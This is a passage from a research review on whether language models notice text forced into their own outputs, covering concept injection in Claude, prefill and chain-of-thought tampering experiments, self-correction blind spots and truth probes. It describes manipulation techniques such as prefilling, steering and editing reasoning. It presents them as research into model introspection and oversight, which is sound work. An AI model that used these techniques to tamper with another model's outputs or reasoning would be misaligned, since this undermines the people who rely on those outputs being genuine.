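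This rules out the simplest shared mechanism, in which attention carries the mismatch from the question as a surprise signal. A shared step is still possible, because information could arrive outside the surprise directions and a feedforward layer could then write a result into them before the verdict. Holding those directions fixed through all the later layers would settle this. The timing is therefore stronger evidence for two mechanisms than the split is, although both results come from one model and a few short prompts. If the mechanisms are separate, a rise in entropy after a forced word does not necessarily mean that the model will disown the word when asked.

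### A forced word that the model accepts as its own

Lindsey's earlier study of nine Anthropic Claude models, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), came closer to changing a model's plan while leaving the question readable. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and asked which word came to mind. Lindsey forced the answer to be a random word, such as "bread", then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude usually called it an accident.

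To change that verdict, Lindsey used concept injection, a form of steering. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the hidden state just before Claude answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted the average state for 100 other words. Adding this vector to the states at the sentence's tokens should make the model represent bread while it processes the sentence, although the sentence never mentions bread. Lindsey added the vector at different layers and tried five strengths.

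For 50 random pairs of sentence and word, Lindsey compared three conditions:

- no injection
- injection of the forced word's own concept
- injection of the concept of some other random word

Another Claude model then judged whether each reply disowned the word. With the matching concept in place, Opus 4.1 disowned the word significantly less often. In one case it accepted "bread" and invented a reason why the word had come to mind, then backed away from that explanation. The effect occurred only in a range of layers and peaked slightly more than halfway up the network.

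The third condition matters most for the interpretation. If any disturbance made Claude more willing to accept a forced word, another random concept would have worked as well. A further control moved the injection to the tokens of the follow-up question, after the forced answer, and had no similar effect, so the concept has to be present before the word appears. Lindsey also had the model copy out the sentence to check that the injection had not overwritten the text.

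Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drops, and many of the other models showed smaller ones. The smaller drops are weak evidence because Lindsey took each model's best result over all layers and strengths. With 50 trials per setting, the best of many settings will usually show some drop by chance.

Lindsey suggests that Claude could reach its verdicts either by consulting a stored prediction of what it was going to say or by working out again from the sentence what it would have said. Lindsey favours the first explanation for Opus 4 and 4.1, but the injection could also work through the second. If the network processes a sentence about a painting as partly about bread, "bread" becomes a more reasonable answer. Being able to copy the words doesn't mean that their meaning is unchanged. The injection may also have made "bread" less surprising when it appeared, so this experiment doesn't rule out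 a role for surprise in Claude, whereas the patching at least partly rules one out in Llama.

A companion experiment makes the simple stored-prediction account less plausible. Lindsey used the same sentences and injections but let Opus 4.1 choose its answer. The model was best at naming the injected word, while still copying the sentence correctly, when the injection came about two thirds of the way through its layers. Injection at that layer did not make it accept a forced word. If acceptance depended only on what the model had been about to say, injecting where it best changed the model's answer should also have made the model accept the forced word.

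The depth of the injection may explain the mismatch. Lindsey suggests that certain attention heads compare the word that appeared with the word that earlier states predicted. These heads read the layer just below their own, so if they are near the middle of the network, an injection at a higher layer doesn't reach them.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found a similar dependence on depth in another kind of self-report. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for fictional characters, then asked it to state the preferences behind its choices. Early in training, the model chose well, but its reports hardly matched its choices (a correlation of 0.25). Later the correlation rose to 0.83, and the learned preferences had moved five or six layers earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the model's existing machinery for putting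 things into words can use only what is stored in early enough layers. In line with this, a 14-billion-parameter model reported its preferences better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

They also distinguish accurate reports from grounded ones. A report is grounded only if the process it describes caused it. By that standard, the forced-word experiment is evidence of grounding, because changing an earlier state changed the report. But the experiment doesn't involve falsehood, since "bread" is an odd reply to a question about what comes to mind, not an untrue one.

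### Objections from the injected-thought experiments

Critics have mostly targeted a different experiment in Lindsey's paper, in which Lindsey told the model that a researcher would inject a "thought" about a word on half of the trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 said yes and named the right word about 20% of the time. No production model gave a false alarm in 100 trials without injection. Objections to this experiment may not apply to the forced-word experiment, where the injection is only a tool and the model has to judge a word in the text rather than detect the injection.

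Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injected-thought test on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. Both models often detected an injection without identifying the concept. Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent replies at its best layer, but its rate of correct names never exceeded 14%, and 75% of its wrong guesses were "apple". When the injection stopped before the reply began, detection stayed about the same, but correct names became much less common for injections in the middle and late layers. This suggests correct names come largely from the injected vector making the model more likely to mention the concept.

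This objection applies only to injected thoughts. A detector that registers only that something is odd, not what it is, would respond the same way to "bread" and to an unrelated concept, but the two had different effects in the forced-word experiment. A detector triggered by the injection should also make the model more suspicious of its answer, but the matching concept made it less suspicious. Lederman and Mahowald limit their conclusion to knowledge of injections, and one of their own tests supports treating injected thoughts and out-of-place words separately. They replaced the model's "Ok" with an out-of-place word such as "Bread" before asking about injected thoughts. Without an injection, neither model ever claimed to detect one, so a strange word in the text did not prompt that claim by itself.

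The entropy objection is more relevant. A model normally strongly prefers "no" when asked about injected thoughts. If steering blurs its predictions, that preference weakens and "yes" becomes more likely, even though the model has detected nothing. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) raised this problem for yes-or-no questions, and *Introspection or entropy?* tested it on 14 open-weight models. On average, injection moved answers about injected thoughts towards "yes" no more than it moved answers to questions such as whether the Earth is flat. Preferences for "yes" also weakened in many cases. When the question named a particular concept, no model shifted significantly more towards "yes" when that concept was the one injected.

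The effect differed widely between models, in both directions, which the average does not show. The steering also stayed on while the models replied, and a member of the *Latent Introspection* team objected that this adds the very noise that blurs the answer. *Latent Introspection* injects concepts only into earlier context and switches the steering off before the reply. Its 32-billion-parameter Qwen model still denied the injection in its output, but the logit lens showed a detection signal that faded in the final layers. Giving the model accurate information about how such introspection could work raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) also reports detection without false positives across a range of prompts.

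Blurred predictions could in principle also affect Claude's verdict on a forced word. Claude usually calls the word an accident, so weakening that preference would make it accept more words as intended. Lindsey's controls address most of this concern. The injection covered only the sentence and was off during the reply, and an unrelated concept should blur the predictions about as much as a matching one. The null result for matching concepts in open models is still a reason for caution, because the forced-word finding depends on a difference between matching and unrelated concepts.

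The third objection is a failed replication. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no full success in 400 trials, where success meant detecting the injected thought at once, naming it and staying coherent. The trials used only two concepts and a version of the model compressed to 8-bit numbers. Lederman and Mahowald got positive results from the same model, and the choice of layer may explain much of the difference. Their best results came at layer 30 of 126, where Llama detected 32% of injections and named 13% correctly. The failed replication tested layers 70 to 100. At layer 80, Lederman and Mahowald found that only 0.7% of coherent replies named the concept correctly, a rate that would give about three successes in 400 trials.

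The failed replication did not include a forced answer, so it is not direct evidence against Lindsey's result on forced answers. Its author suspects that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training, and notes that the entropy account has not been tested on any Anthropic model. Neither dispute settles whether the forced-word effect exists outside Claude, whose weights are not public. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked ten open-weight models Lindsey's question after harmful prefills, without injecting concepts. They found that disowning the text depended largely on the mechanisms by which models refuse harmful requests.

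## Whether models report or correct text they did not write

Outside researchers cannot read the hidden states of most leading models, but they can insert text into some of these models' answers and see what the models write next. If a model objects to false insertions more often than to true ones, it must process the two differently, so objections are evidence of some internal signal. A failure to object is much weaker evidence that there is no such signal, since the models that Chen and colleagues tested let false claims stand in one request and corrected them in another. Corrections are also ambiguous, because a model may return to its usual answer by working it out again from the question, without registering that the inserted text was wrong or that someone else wrote it.

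### Detection and resistance

Wang and colleagues measured separately whether models report text they did not write and whether they correct it. They had GPT-5 write 1,527 questions about everyday choices, such as indie games versus blockbuster games, and excluded questions with factual answers. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it chose the same option in all seven wordings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

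The researchers then inserted unfinished reasoning, the opening of an answer, or a complete earlier answer. The inserted text argued either for the model's usual choice or for the other one. After a complete answer, the user asked for a final choice. In the main test, the model itself had written these passages on instruction, so their style should have been fairly close to its own. The researchers counted a final choice that differed from the inserted one as resistance. To test detection, they asked the model afterwards who had written the earlier text and allowed only an immediate "me" or "not me".

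When the text opposed its preference, Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 55 to 68%, depending on the kind of insertion. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of insertions that the model catches and the share of untouched answers that it accepts as its own. Opus accepted every untouched answer, so 68% means that it caught only about 35% of the insertions:

(0.35 + 1.00) / 2 ≈ 0.68

Four of the eight models caught almost none of the inserted text. But detection depends heavily on how the researchers ask. When Opus could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy rose to 96% for inserted reasoning that opposed its preference. Reasoning might bring out a signal that was already there, or it might give the model time to reread the text and look for oddities, which a person could do without access to its internal states.

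Models rarely mention replaced text unprompted. In a separate test on ordinary conversations, Opus 4.6, when asked, ranked a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. When 14 models were told only to continue, just Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned the replacement, and they seldom did.

Detection and resistance had a correlation of only 0.08 across models, kinds of insertion and directions. That figure compares average rates, so it does not show that the two are unrelated within one model's answers. For inserted reasoning that opposed Opus's preference, Wang and colleagues report percentages that imply Opus resisted in about two thirds of the cases it later flagged and in under 40% of those it did not. This link may not come from a shared internal signal, because the detection question came after the continuation, when Opus could already read any abrupt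 change of mind in the text. Opus also often did one without the other. It resisted without flagging anything in 25% of these reasoning trials, and when the insertion was the opening of an answer, it flagged the text but went along with it in 28%.

### Style and preference

Detection and resistance also depended on different features of the text. Wang and colleagues had four other models rephrase the insertions without changing the position they argued for. In a regression on Opus's answers, rephrasing multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, which would raise a detection rate of 10% to about 34%. Arguing against Opus's preference multiplied the odds of detection by only 1.7, but it multiplied the odds of resistance by 32. Rephrasing had no clear effect on resistance once the regression allowed for differences between questions. Opposing a model's preference made resistance more likely in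 all eight models. Rephrasing made detection more likely in the three Claude models but not in Gemini 3 Flash, whose detection depended on preference instead.

Text in another model's style probably contains more words to which Opus gives a low probability, and those low probabilities could be the cue. Wang and colleagues could not test this because they had no access to internal states. Style cannot explain every report, since Claude usually disowned the single random words that Lindsey forced into its output.

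Opus's explanations may not identify the cue it used to detect inserted reasoning. When it flagged such reasoning, it cited an odd format 97% of the time, mostly the visible tag that marked the passage as thinking. But Opus accepted the untouched answers, and an example of one in the paper's appendix has the same kind of tag. Cetoli's models also gave false explanations for the odd words in their answers.

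Resistance does not necessarily mean that the model recognizes the text as foreign. In one trial, the inserted earlier answer chose an open-plan workspace over a private nook. Opus then chose the nook but accepted the earlier answer as its own, explaining that its first answer "leaned toward what sounds good socially". In about 40% of the 596 resisted continuations that Wang and colleagues classified, Opus drifted back to its usual choice without acknowledging the inserted position.

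Preferring blockbuster games is not false, so none of this shows whether a model registers falsehood.

### Edits to a chain of thought

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives them more of their own text to recognise. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, altered half of the chains written by four open models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) on science, general knowledge and competition maths questions. Guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time. The edits were drastic. One deleted the second half of the chain, another replaced the whole chain with a different model's, and a third inserted a step unrelated to the problem.

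When warned that someone might have edited the chain, the models did only modestly better than guessing, and the difference was often not significant. Without a warning, they were at chance. They did no better when they had to flag edits while still reasoning, and some scores fell below 50%. Missed edits alone can't explain those scores, because a model that never flagged anything would still be right about the unedited half. Napa and colleagues suggest that models follow instructions less reliably inside their reasoning than in their final answers, so part of the problem may be in reporting the edits.

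The models were about as good at detecting edits to another model's reasoning as to their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a general ability to detect abnormal reasoning rather than on familiarity with their own. The comparison can only rule out a large advantage for a model's own reasoning, because with 200 general knowledge questions per condition, only differences of roughly ten percentage points or more are significant. The replaced chains are more direct evidence, because a model familiar with its own reasoning should easily detect that another model had written the entire chain, and these models mostly did not.

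When Napa and colleagues told the models what kind of edit to look for and asked where it was, the models located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5 to 89.5% of the general knowledge questions. They located deleted or paraphrased steps in only a few per cent. Like "scarf" in the capital of Australia example, the irrelevant step is out of place whether or not it is true. When the inserted step was on topic but did not follow from the steps before it, detection fell well below chance.

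A false insertion can be much less conspicuous. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took a multiplication that DeepSeek-R1 had solved correctly, 38,697,082 × 4,133,991 = 159,973,388,714,262, and changed a single digit of the product, so that 388 became 389. They gave the altered reasoning back to the model as its "previous thought". R1 worked through the multiplication again and reached the correct final addition:

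159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082

The sum ends in 388,714,262, but R1 wrote 389,714,262, the altered value. The steps before it were right, so R1 seems to have copied the result from the earlier text. Similarly, the models that Niu and colleagues tested became more likely to repeat any word in their context. Models caught the change more often when more digits were wrong.

This result is weak evidence that R1 registered the error and overrode its own calculation. One wrong digit in the middle of a 15-digit product may not have been improbable to the model, which cannot easily predict such a product without working through it. The experiment also used very few problems, and Cui and colleagues put the altered reasoning in the user's message, so the experiment did not involve forced decoding.

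### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) is the closest behavioural test of a forced falsehood. It places the same mistake either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. In one example, the question is what 1 + 1 is, and the inserted text is "The answer is 3." The model ended its turn without correcting this text when it appeared as the model's own answer, but when the user had written it, the model replied that the answer was wrong and gave 2.

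Tsui tested 14 models that do not reason at length before answering, and counted how often they still reached the correct answer:

| Inserted error | In the model's turn | In the user's message | In the model's turn, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a trivial question | 50% | 91% | 96% |
| Mistake added to a school maths solution | 18% | 88% | 80% |
| Mistake from a real model-written solution | 20% | 62% | 50% |

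Tsui summarises the gap as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy in the model's turn / accuracy in the user's message)

It averaged 64.5%, though models differed widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 98% of errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B recovered from 0.4%.

If the model responds correctly to a user message containing the wrong solution, it can solve the problem, so inability to solve it cannot explain why the model leaves the error uncorrected in its own turn. But the model may have solved the problem from scratch in the new turn without detecting the error. In its own turn, the most natural continuation after a finished answer is often to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of starting a new turn.

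Steering supports the idea that the ability to correct errors is present but inactive. Tsui compared hidden states at the last token of an error when the error was in the model's own turn and when it was in the user's message, then used the average difference to shift the state towards the user-message condition. On the school maths problems, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in its own turn from 2% to 26%, while a random vector of the same length left it at 2%. The hidden state at the error therefore carries information about whose turn it is, which affects whether a correction follows. The direction contrasts two copies of the same false text, so it is not a falsehood signal. At the highest strength, Llama sometimes printed the marker for a new assistant turn before correcting the error, as if it were replying to someone else.

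Adding "Wait" worked even better, reducing the blind spot by 89%. Its effect on the hidden states had almost no component along the steering direction, so it probably works through a different mechanism. People and models often write "Wait" just before a correction, which likely leads the model to predict one. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) compared adding "Wait," with adding nothing and with adding "Wait, I made a mistake". When "Wait," led a model to acknowledge an error, its accuracy matched that after the full admission. Otherwise, its accuracy was about the same as with nothing added.

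Adding "Wait" therefore seems to create some of the model's doubt about its answer. A correction that follows shows that the model can find the right answer when prompted to look, but not that it had already marked the old answer as wrong. Adding "Wait" to correct answers too, and counting how many the model changes, would show how much doubt the word creates on its own.

The errors Tsui inserted are also ones the models might never have made. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected in their own answers, and put them in the user's message, the models corrected only 4 to 11% of them. The inserted errors isolate the effect of whose turn contains the error, but they greatly overstate how many of its own mistakes a model could fix by rechecking its answer.

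### Whether training data explain the silence

Tsui attributes the blind spot to post-training examples, which usually show answers without mistakes or corrections. In five common datasets, the median example contained none of the words that Tsui counted as correction markers, such as "Wait", "But" and "However". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 markers. Part of this difference must come from length, since long reasoning contains more of almost any word.

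Fine-tuning provides better evidence. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 5,306 reasoning examples, its accuracy on errors in its own turn rose from 14% to 62% on trivial questions and from 2% to 36% on school maths. The blind spot shrank by 76%, partly because accuracy on errors in the user's message fell from 80% to 68% on trivial questions and from 65% to 56% on school maths.

Other experiments suggest that the number of corrections in the training data matters little. *First Try Matters* (2025) describes fine-tuning two models on solutions to the same 6,000 maths problems, while varying the share of solutions that corrected a wrong first answer from 0 to 100%. The remaining solutions only rechecked an answer that was already right. Models trained on more corrections did no better. The experiments tested maths training in general, not recovery from inserted errors, but Tsui's examples may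 likewise have helped by teaching the model to keep checking.

Pretraining also affects whether models correct errors. Essential AI found that models with no post-training could recover from mistakes inserted into a chain of thought, and did so more often the longer they had trained, even without "Wait". *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that models learned to correct errors when pretrained on maths solutions containing mistakes and immediate corrections, but that fine-tuning did not teach this effectively. Fine-tuning may only be able to bring out an ability that pretraining has already created, which would explain why this finding seems to contradict Tsui's result.

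Results from the Qwen3 models support the same conclusion. Qwen3-14B can answer with or without a long chain of thought, using the same weights. When its own turn contained errors, it reached the right answer 84% of the time in thinking mode and 12% of the time in non-thinking mode. Adding "Wait" in non-thinking mode raised the 12% to 87%. The model had learned to correct errors, so a lack of correction examples in training cannot be the whole explanation. Training seems to have tied corrections to a particular format, and the model's failure to correct errors outside that format reveals little about what it registers internally.

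Even in that format, models that recognise a problem do not always recover from it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted unhelpful passages into the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When asked directly, the larger models almost always recognised that a passage solving an unrelated question did not address the one they had been given. Their accuracy still dropped sharply when the same passages were inserted into their own reasoning. Passages that addressed the right question but contained mistakes were much harder to identify, even when the researchers asked about them, so models may fail to recover from those because they do not notice the mistakes. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most with mistaken passages and with full-length ones about a slightly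 different question, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level.

The researchers read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures after short irrelevant insertions. In 28, the model had continued the irrelevant line of thought. It rechecked its reasoning at least once in 29 of the 30, but it checked only steps within that line of thought, never whether it was solving the right problem.

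## Whether hidden states encode falsehood or only unlikelihood

After "The capital of Australia is", the word "Sydney" is both false and improbable. Probes that separate true continuations from false ones, including Marín's, may therefore measure only how likely the last word was.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need statements in which truth and likelihood disagree, and negation is an easy way to make them. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, point out that after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. A few words can therefore fill all four combinations:

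| | Likely last word | Unlikely last word |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is in France | Paris is not in Japan |
| False | Paris is not in France | Paris is in Japan |

Many experiments compare only sentences like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", where truth and likelihood change together and either could explain the result. Training a probe on these sentences and testing it on their negations is more informative. A probe that detects truth should still work, while one that detects likelihood should be wrong nearly every time.

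Association is another possible explanation. "Paris" and "France" often occur together, and a hidden state could encode this whatever the sentence claims. But a linear probe cannot separate true sentences from false ones using only this association and the presence of "not". Suppose it adds *a* for an associated pair, *b* for "not" and a constant *c*, and classifies a sentence as true if the total is above zero. To classify "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Japan" as true, it needs a + c > 0 and b + c > 0, so a + b + 2c must be positive. To classify "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is in Japan" as false, it needs a + b + c < 0 and c < 0, so a + b + 2c must be negative. No weights satisfy both conditions. If a linear probe gets all four sentences right, the network must already have combined the association with the negation.

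### The first truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from the hidden states of OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-2-7B. They used 6,084 statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and tested the classifier on topics left out of its training. It was right 71% of the time for OPT and 83% for LLaMA-2. They made most of the false statements by taking a value from another row of a table, producing sentences like "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". The wrong value is usually less likely than the right one, so truth and likelihood mostly change together in this dataset too.

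Azaria and Mitchell argue that likelihood is a weak guide to truth because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are. To cancel those factors, they compared each sentence's probability after "It is true that" with its probability after "It is false that". With OPT, this test was right only 56% of the time. But the test does not isolate how improbable the value swapped in to make a sentence false is, and a classifier that detected this could do better without any information about truth.

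In these early studies, the models mostly read complete sentences that they had not generated, though Azaria and Mitchell also tested sentences that a language model had written. The researchers supplied every token, as in forced decoding, but the sentences did not continue an answer the model had begun. Azaria and Mitchell still expected a signal, because a false statement changes what is likely to come next. Ravfogel and colleagues later built this idea into their toy model.

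According to Marks and Tegmark, Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes did not generalise to statements containing "not". A probe that detects likelihood or association would fail this way. Other work from 2023 compared probing a model with questioning it directly, and the probes did slightly better. Some researchers had likened this advantage to deception by the model, but the two methods disagreed mostly when at least one of them was uncertain.

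### Truth and likelihood in LLaMA-2

In some of the datasets Marks and Tegmark built, false statements tend to be more likely than true ones. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. For translations of Spanish words, the correlations were 0.95 for plain statements and −0.89 for negated ones.

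They also trained probes on likelihood alone, using 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely one. These probes classified the plain translations well but did worse than chance on datasets where truth and likelihood diverge. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations generalised better than probes trained on the statements alone. Most of the gain came on negated translations, where a probe based only on likelihood could not have improved.

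The failure of the likelihood probes is weaker evidence than this gain, because likelihood may have more than one representation. Asvin G. and Lindsey found two sets of surprise directions in Llama-3.1-70B that were nearly unrelated but had the same effect. A truth probe could be detecting a representation of likelihood that the nonfactual text did not reveal.

LLaMA-2-13B seems to compute something like association first and truth later. In its early layers, the direction separating true from false statements about which country a city is in is opposite to the direction for their negations. Deeper in the model, the two directions are at right angles, and in later layers they align. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent how closely the city and country are associated, and that later layers represent a more abstract property that also applies to negated sentences.

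Where the hidden state is read also matters for forced decoding. Marks and Tegmark gave the model labelled examples followed by the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, then patched in hidden states from a run with "Toronto". One group of states that changed the model's verdict was at the statement's last word and the full stop after it. They trained their probes at the full stop because the largest differences at the last word sometimes reflected only which word it was. An experiment that reads the state only at a forced "Sydney" could have the same problem.

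Their steering results are harder to interpret. They added probe directions to the hidden states for statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" and measured how far the model's answer shifted. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction from the plain and negated city statements scored 0.85, and one from the likelihood data scored 0.70. The test statements were plain translations, for which truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95, so the test could hardly separate the two. The larger model gives better evidence. When the researchers tried to make it label true statements "FALSE", the truth direction scored 0.95 and the likelihood direction 0.27. Repeating the test on negated translations would be more decisive.

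### The correct sum before a wrong answer

A model's own mistakes are another source of false but likely statements. If the model always writes its most probable token, then when it answers wrongly, it has given the wrong token a higher probability than the right one.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied such mistakes in Gemma 2 2B in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They gave the model sums such as 327 + 471 and used probes to read the hidden state at the equals sign, before it had written any of the answer. Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so the probes only had to identify the hundreds digit. In about 320,000 sums, Gemma made 3,329 errors, and the hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of them.

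One of the probes projects the hidden state x onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle, much like reading the hour on a clock:

θ = atan2(w₁ · x, w₂ · x)

digit = 10θ / 2π

The vectors w₁ and w₂ are adjusted during training. This probe worked well, while a linear one that treated the digits as points along a line failed. Sun and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict the digit Gemma was about to write and another to predict the correct digit. The better probes exceeded 90% accuracy on both tasks in the last layers. Gemma had answered half of the 800 sums in the dataset wrongly, so a probe that found only Gemma's own digit would match the correct digit half the time. A probe with 90% accuracy must find the correct digit in at least 80% of the sums Gemma got wrong.

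Sun and colleagues then trained error detectors, some of which flagged a sum when the two predicted digits differed. Most detectors were over 90% accurate, and some approached 95%. On word problems that Gemma solved in steps, detectors trained only on bare sums still reached about 85%. The best accuracy fell to 72% when Gemma wrote its reasoning in free form.

Sun and colleagues found evidence that the probes were not doing the addition themselves. Probes could read the digits of both input numbers at layer 5 with 88 to 100% accuracy, but could read the correct sum only in much later layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the later states probably contain partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the probes refine.

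The way the sums were chosen allows another explanation for the detectors' results. Gemma gets only about 1% of these sums wrong, but errors make up half the dataset. Suppose a hidden state encodes 6 as slightly more likely than 7. In ordinary use, 6 might usually be right, but in this dataset such close cases are probably mostly errors, so a detector could learn to predict 7 even if the network had not computed the answer. Sun and colleagues compared their detectors only with guessing. Comparing them with a detector based on Gemma's output probabilities, or using correct sums for which those probabilities were equally close, would test this explanation.

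The signal must also predict the mistake rather than react to a wrong digit, because the causal mask prevents the hidden state at the equals sign from depending on the answer that follows. Gemma seems to make little use of this information even when prompted to check. Sun and colleagues had it redo steps that the detector flagged, after a message such as "That step looks suspicious", and it corrected at most 11.8% of the 178 real errors.

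### Reading a wrong sum

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, tested whether models use the correct sum to judge a wrong one in the text. Four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters read a word problem and a worked solution, then completed a statement about whether the solution was valid. In some solutions, only the equation was wrong, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." In others, the final answer repeated the error, so Jane had 16 apples. The models scored a point only if they rejected the wrong solution and also accepted a correct version of it:

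| Model | Error in the equation only | Same error in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 90% | 41% |

All four models gave the right sum every time they completed the equation themselves. They must therefore have assigned "16" a lower probability than the right answer after "5 + 8 =", but they did not reliably reject it. They were more likely to accept the solution when the error was repeated, although it then contained two false statements instead of one.

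Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the verdict to attention heads they call consistency heads, which compare digits in the equation with digits in the final answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one such head attends strongly from each digit of the final answer to the corresponding digit of the equation when the two match. When they gave six of these heads an amplified version of their attention pattern from a solution with mismatched numbers, the model detected many more of the repeated errors. These heads therefore respond to a contradiction within the text, which differs from both falsehood and unlikelihood.

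The models do not use the correct sum, apparently because it becomes available too late. Validation happens mainly in the middle layers, but in three of the models, linear probes could read the correct sum only from higher layers. Phi-3-Mini already had some information about the sum in its middle layers, and it was also the best at detecting repeated errors.

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this explanation by moving the sum to an earlier layer. Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, and every sum and every error was between 10 and 19, so only the second digit could be wrong. They took the hidden state at the first digit from layer 22, where the correct sum is readable, and added it to the state at the second digit in layer 1. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points. The model still had to accept correct solutions to score, so it could not have achieved this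 gain by rejecting everything. The other Qwen model and Phi-3-Mini also improved substantially, but Llama did less well.

This fits the limit described earlier, that a prediction formed in the network's upper layers comes too late for the lower layers at the next position to use. These models contain both the right answer and the imposed error, but they largely fail to compare the two unless researchers bring them together. Bertolazzi and colleagues did not test larger models or harder arithmetic, and a model that reasons at length can redo the sum in its own text before judging the answer.

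### A verdict that forms just after the answer

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports a signal one token after the answer to a factual question. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, always choosing its most probable token, and stated its confidence. A new prompt then gave it the question and its answer, followed by a line break and a request to judge whether the answer was correct. After that, it could answer again. The researchers trained linear probes on the hidden state at the line break, which cannot depend on the request that follows because of the causal mask.

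Gemma got 75.5% of the questions right at first. It endorsed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. The table compares ways of predicting its later behaviour. Each score is the probability that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The combined column uses output probability, stated confidence and, where applicable, other behavioural measures.

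| Prediction | Output probability | Stated confidence | Combined | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on all answers | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Verdict on wrong answers | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Whether a changed answer is right | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Output probability alone can give a model some basis for detecting such errors, because the most probable answer may have a probability of only 30%, which would be a good reason to doubt it. Kumaran and colleagues argue that it gives no basis, since the model already chose the most probable answer, but output probability did predict whether the first answers were right, with a score of 0.76. Their results for wrong answers are more convincing, because output probability barely predicted which mistakes Gemma would flag, while the probe predicted this very well. The signal must therefore contain something other than how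 likely the answer was when Gemma wrote it.

However, the researchers trained this probe to predict Gemma's verdict on its answers, and that verdict was wrong for about two thirds of the answers Gemma got wrong. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only at 0.46 with whether the answer was right. The score therefore seems to reflect Gemma's assessment of an answer, which can be mistaken in the same way as the answer.

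The last row concerns the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed. The probe was slightly better than chance at predicting which changes would produce a correct answer, and the behavioural measures were not. The probe's advantage was similar in Qwen 2.5 7B, at 0.68 against 0.58. For Gemma, a classifier that used only the wording and length of questions and answers scored 0.585 at predicting correct second answers. If that figure covers the same 856 cases, the internal signal adds little. When Kumaran and colleagues controlled for how often Gemma found the right answer in 20 random attempts, the probe still improved predictions of whether Gemma's second answer would be correct.

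To test whether the state at the line break affects the verdict, one experiment replaced the answer's token embeddings with averages. Gemma's ability to distinguish right from wrong answers almost disappeared. Restoring the original state at the line break in layer 30 recovered about 74% of that ability. Restoring the state one token later had no effect, although probes could read the verdict at several later positions too. Removing only the state at the line break did not reduce the ability, because the last token of the answer carried much of the same information. The restored state might also contain the answer itself for later layers to evaluate, so the result does not prove that Gemma had finished evaluating the answer at the line break.

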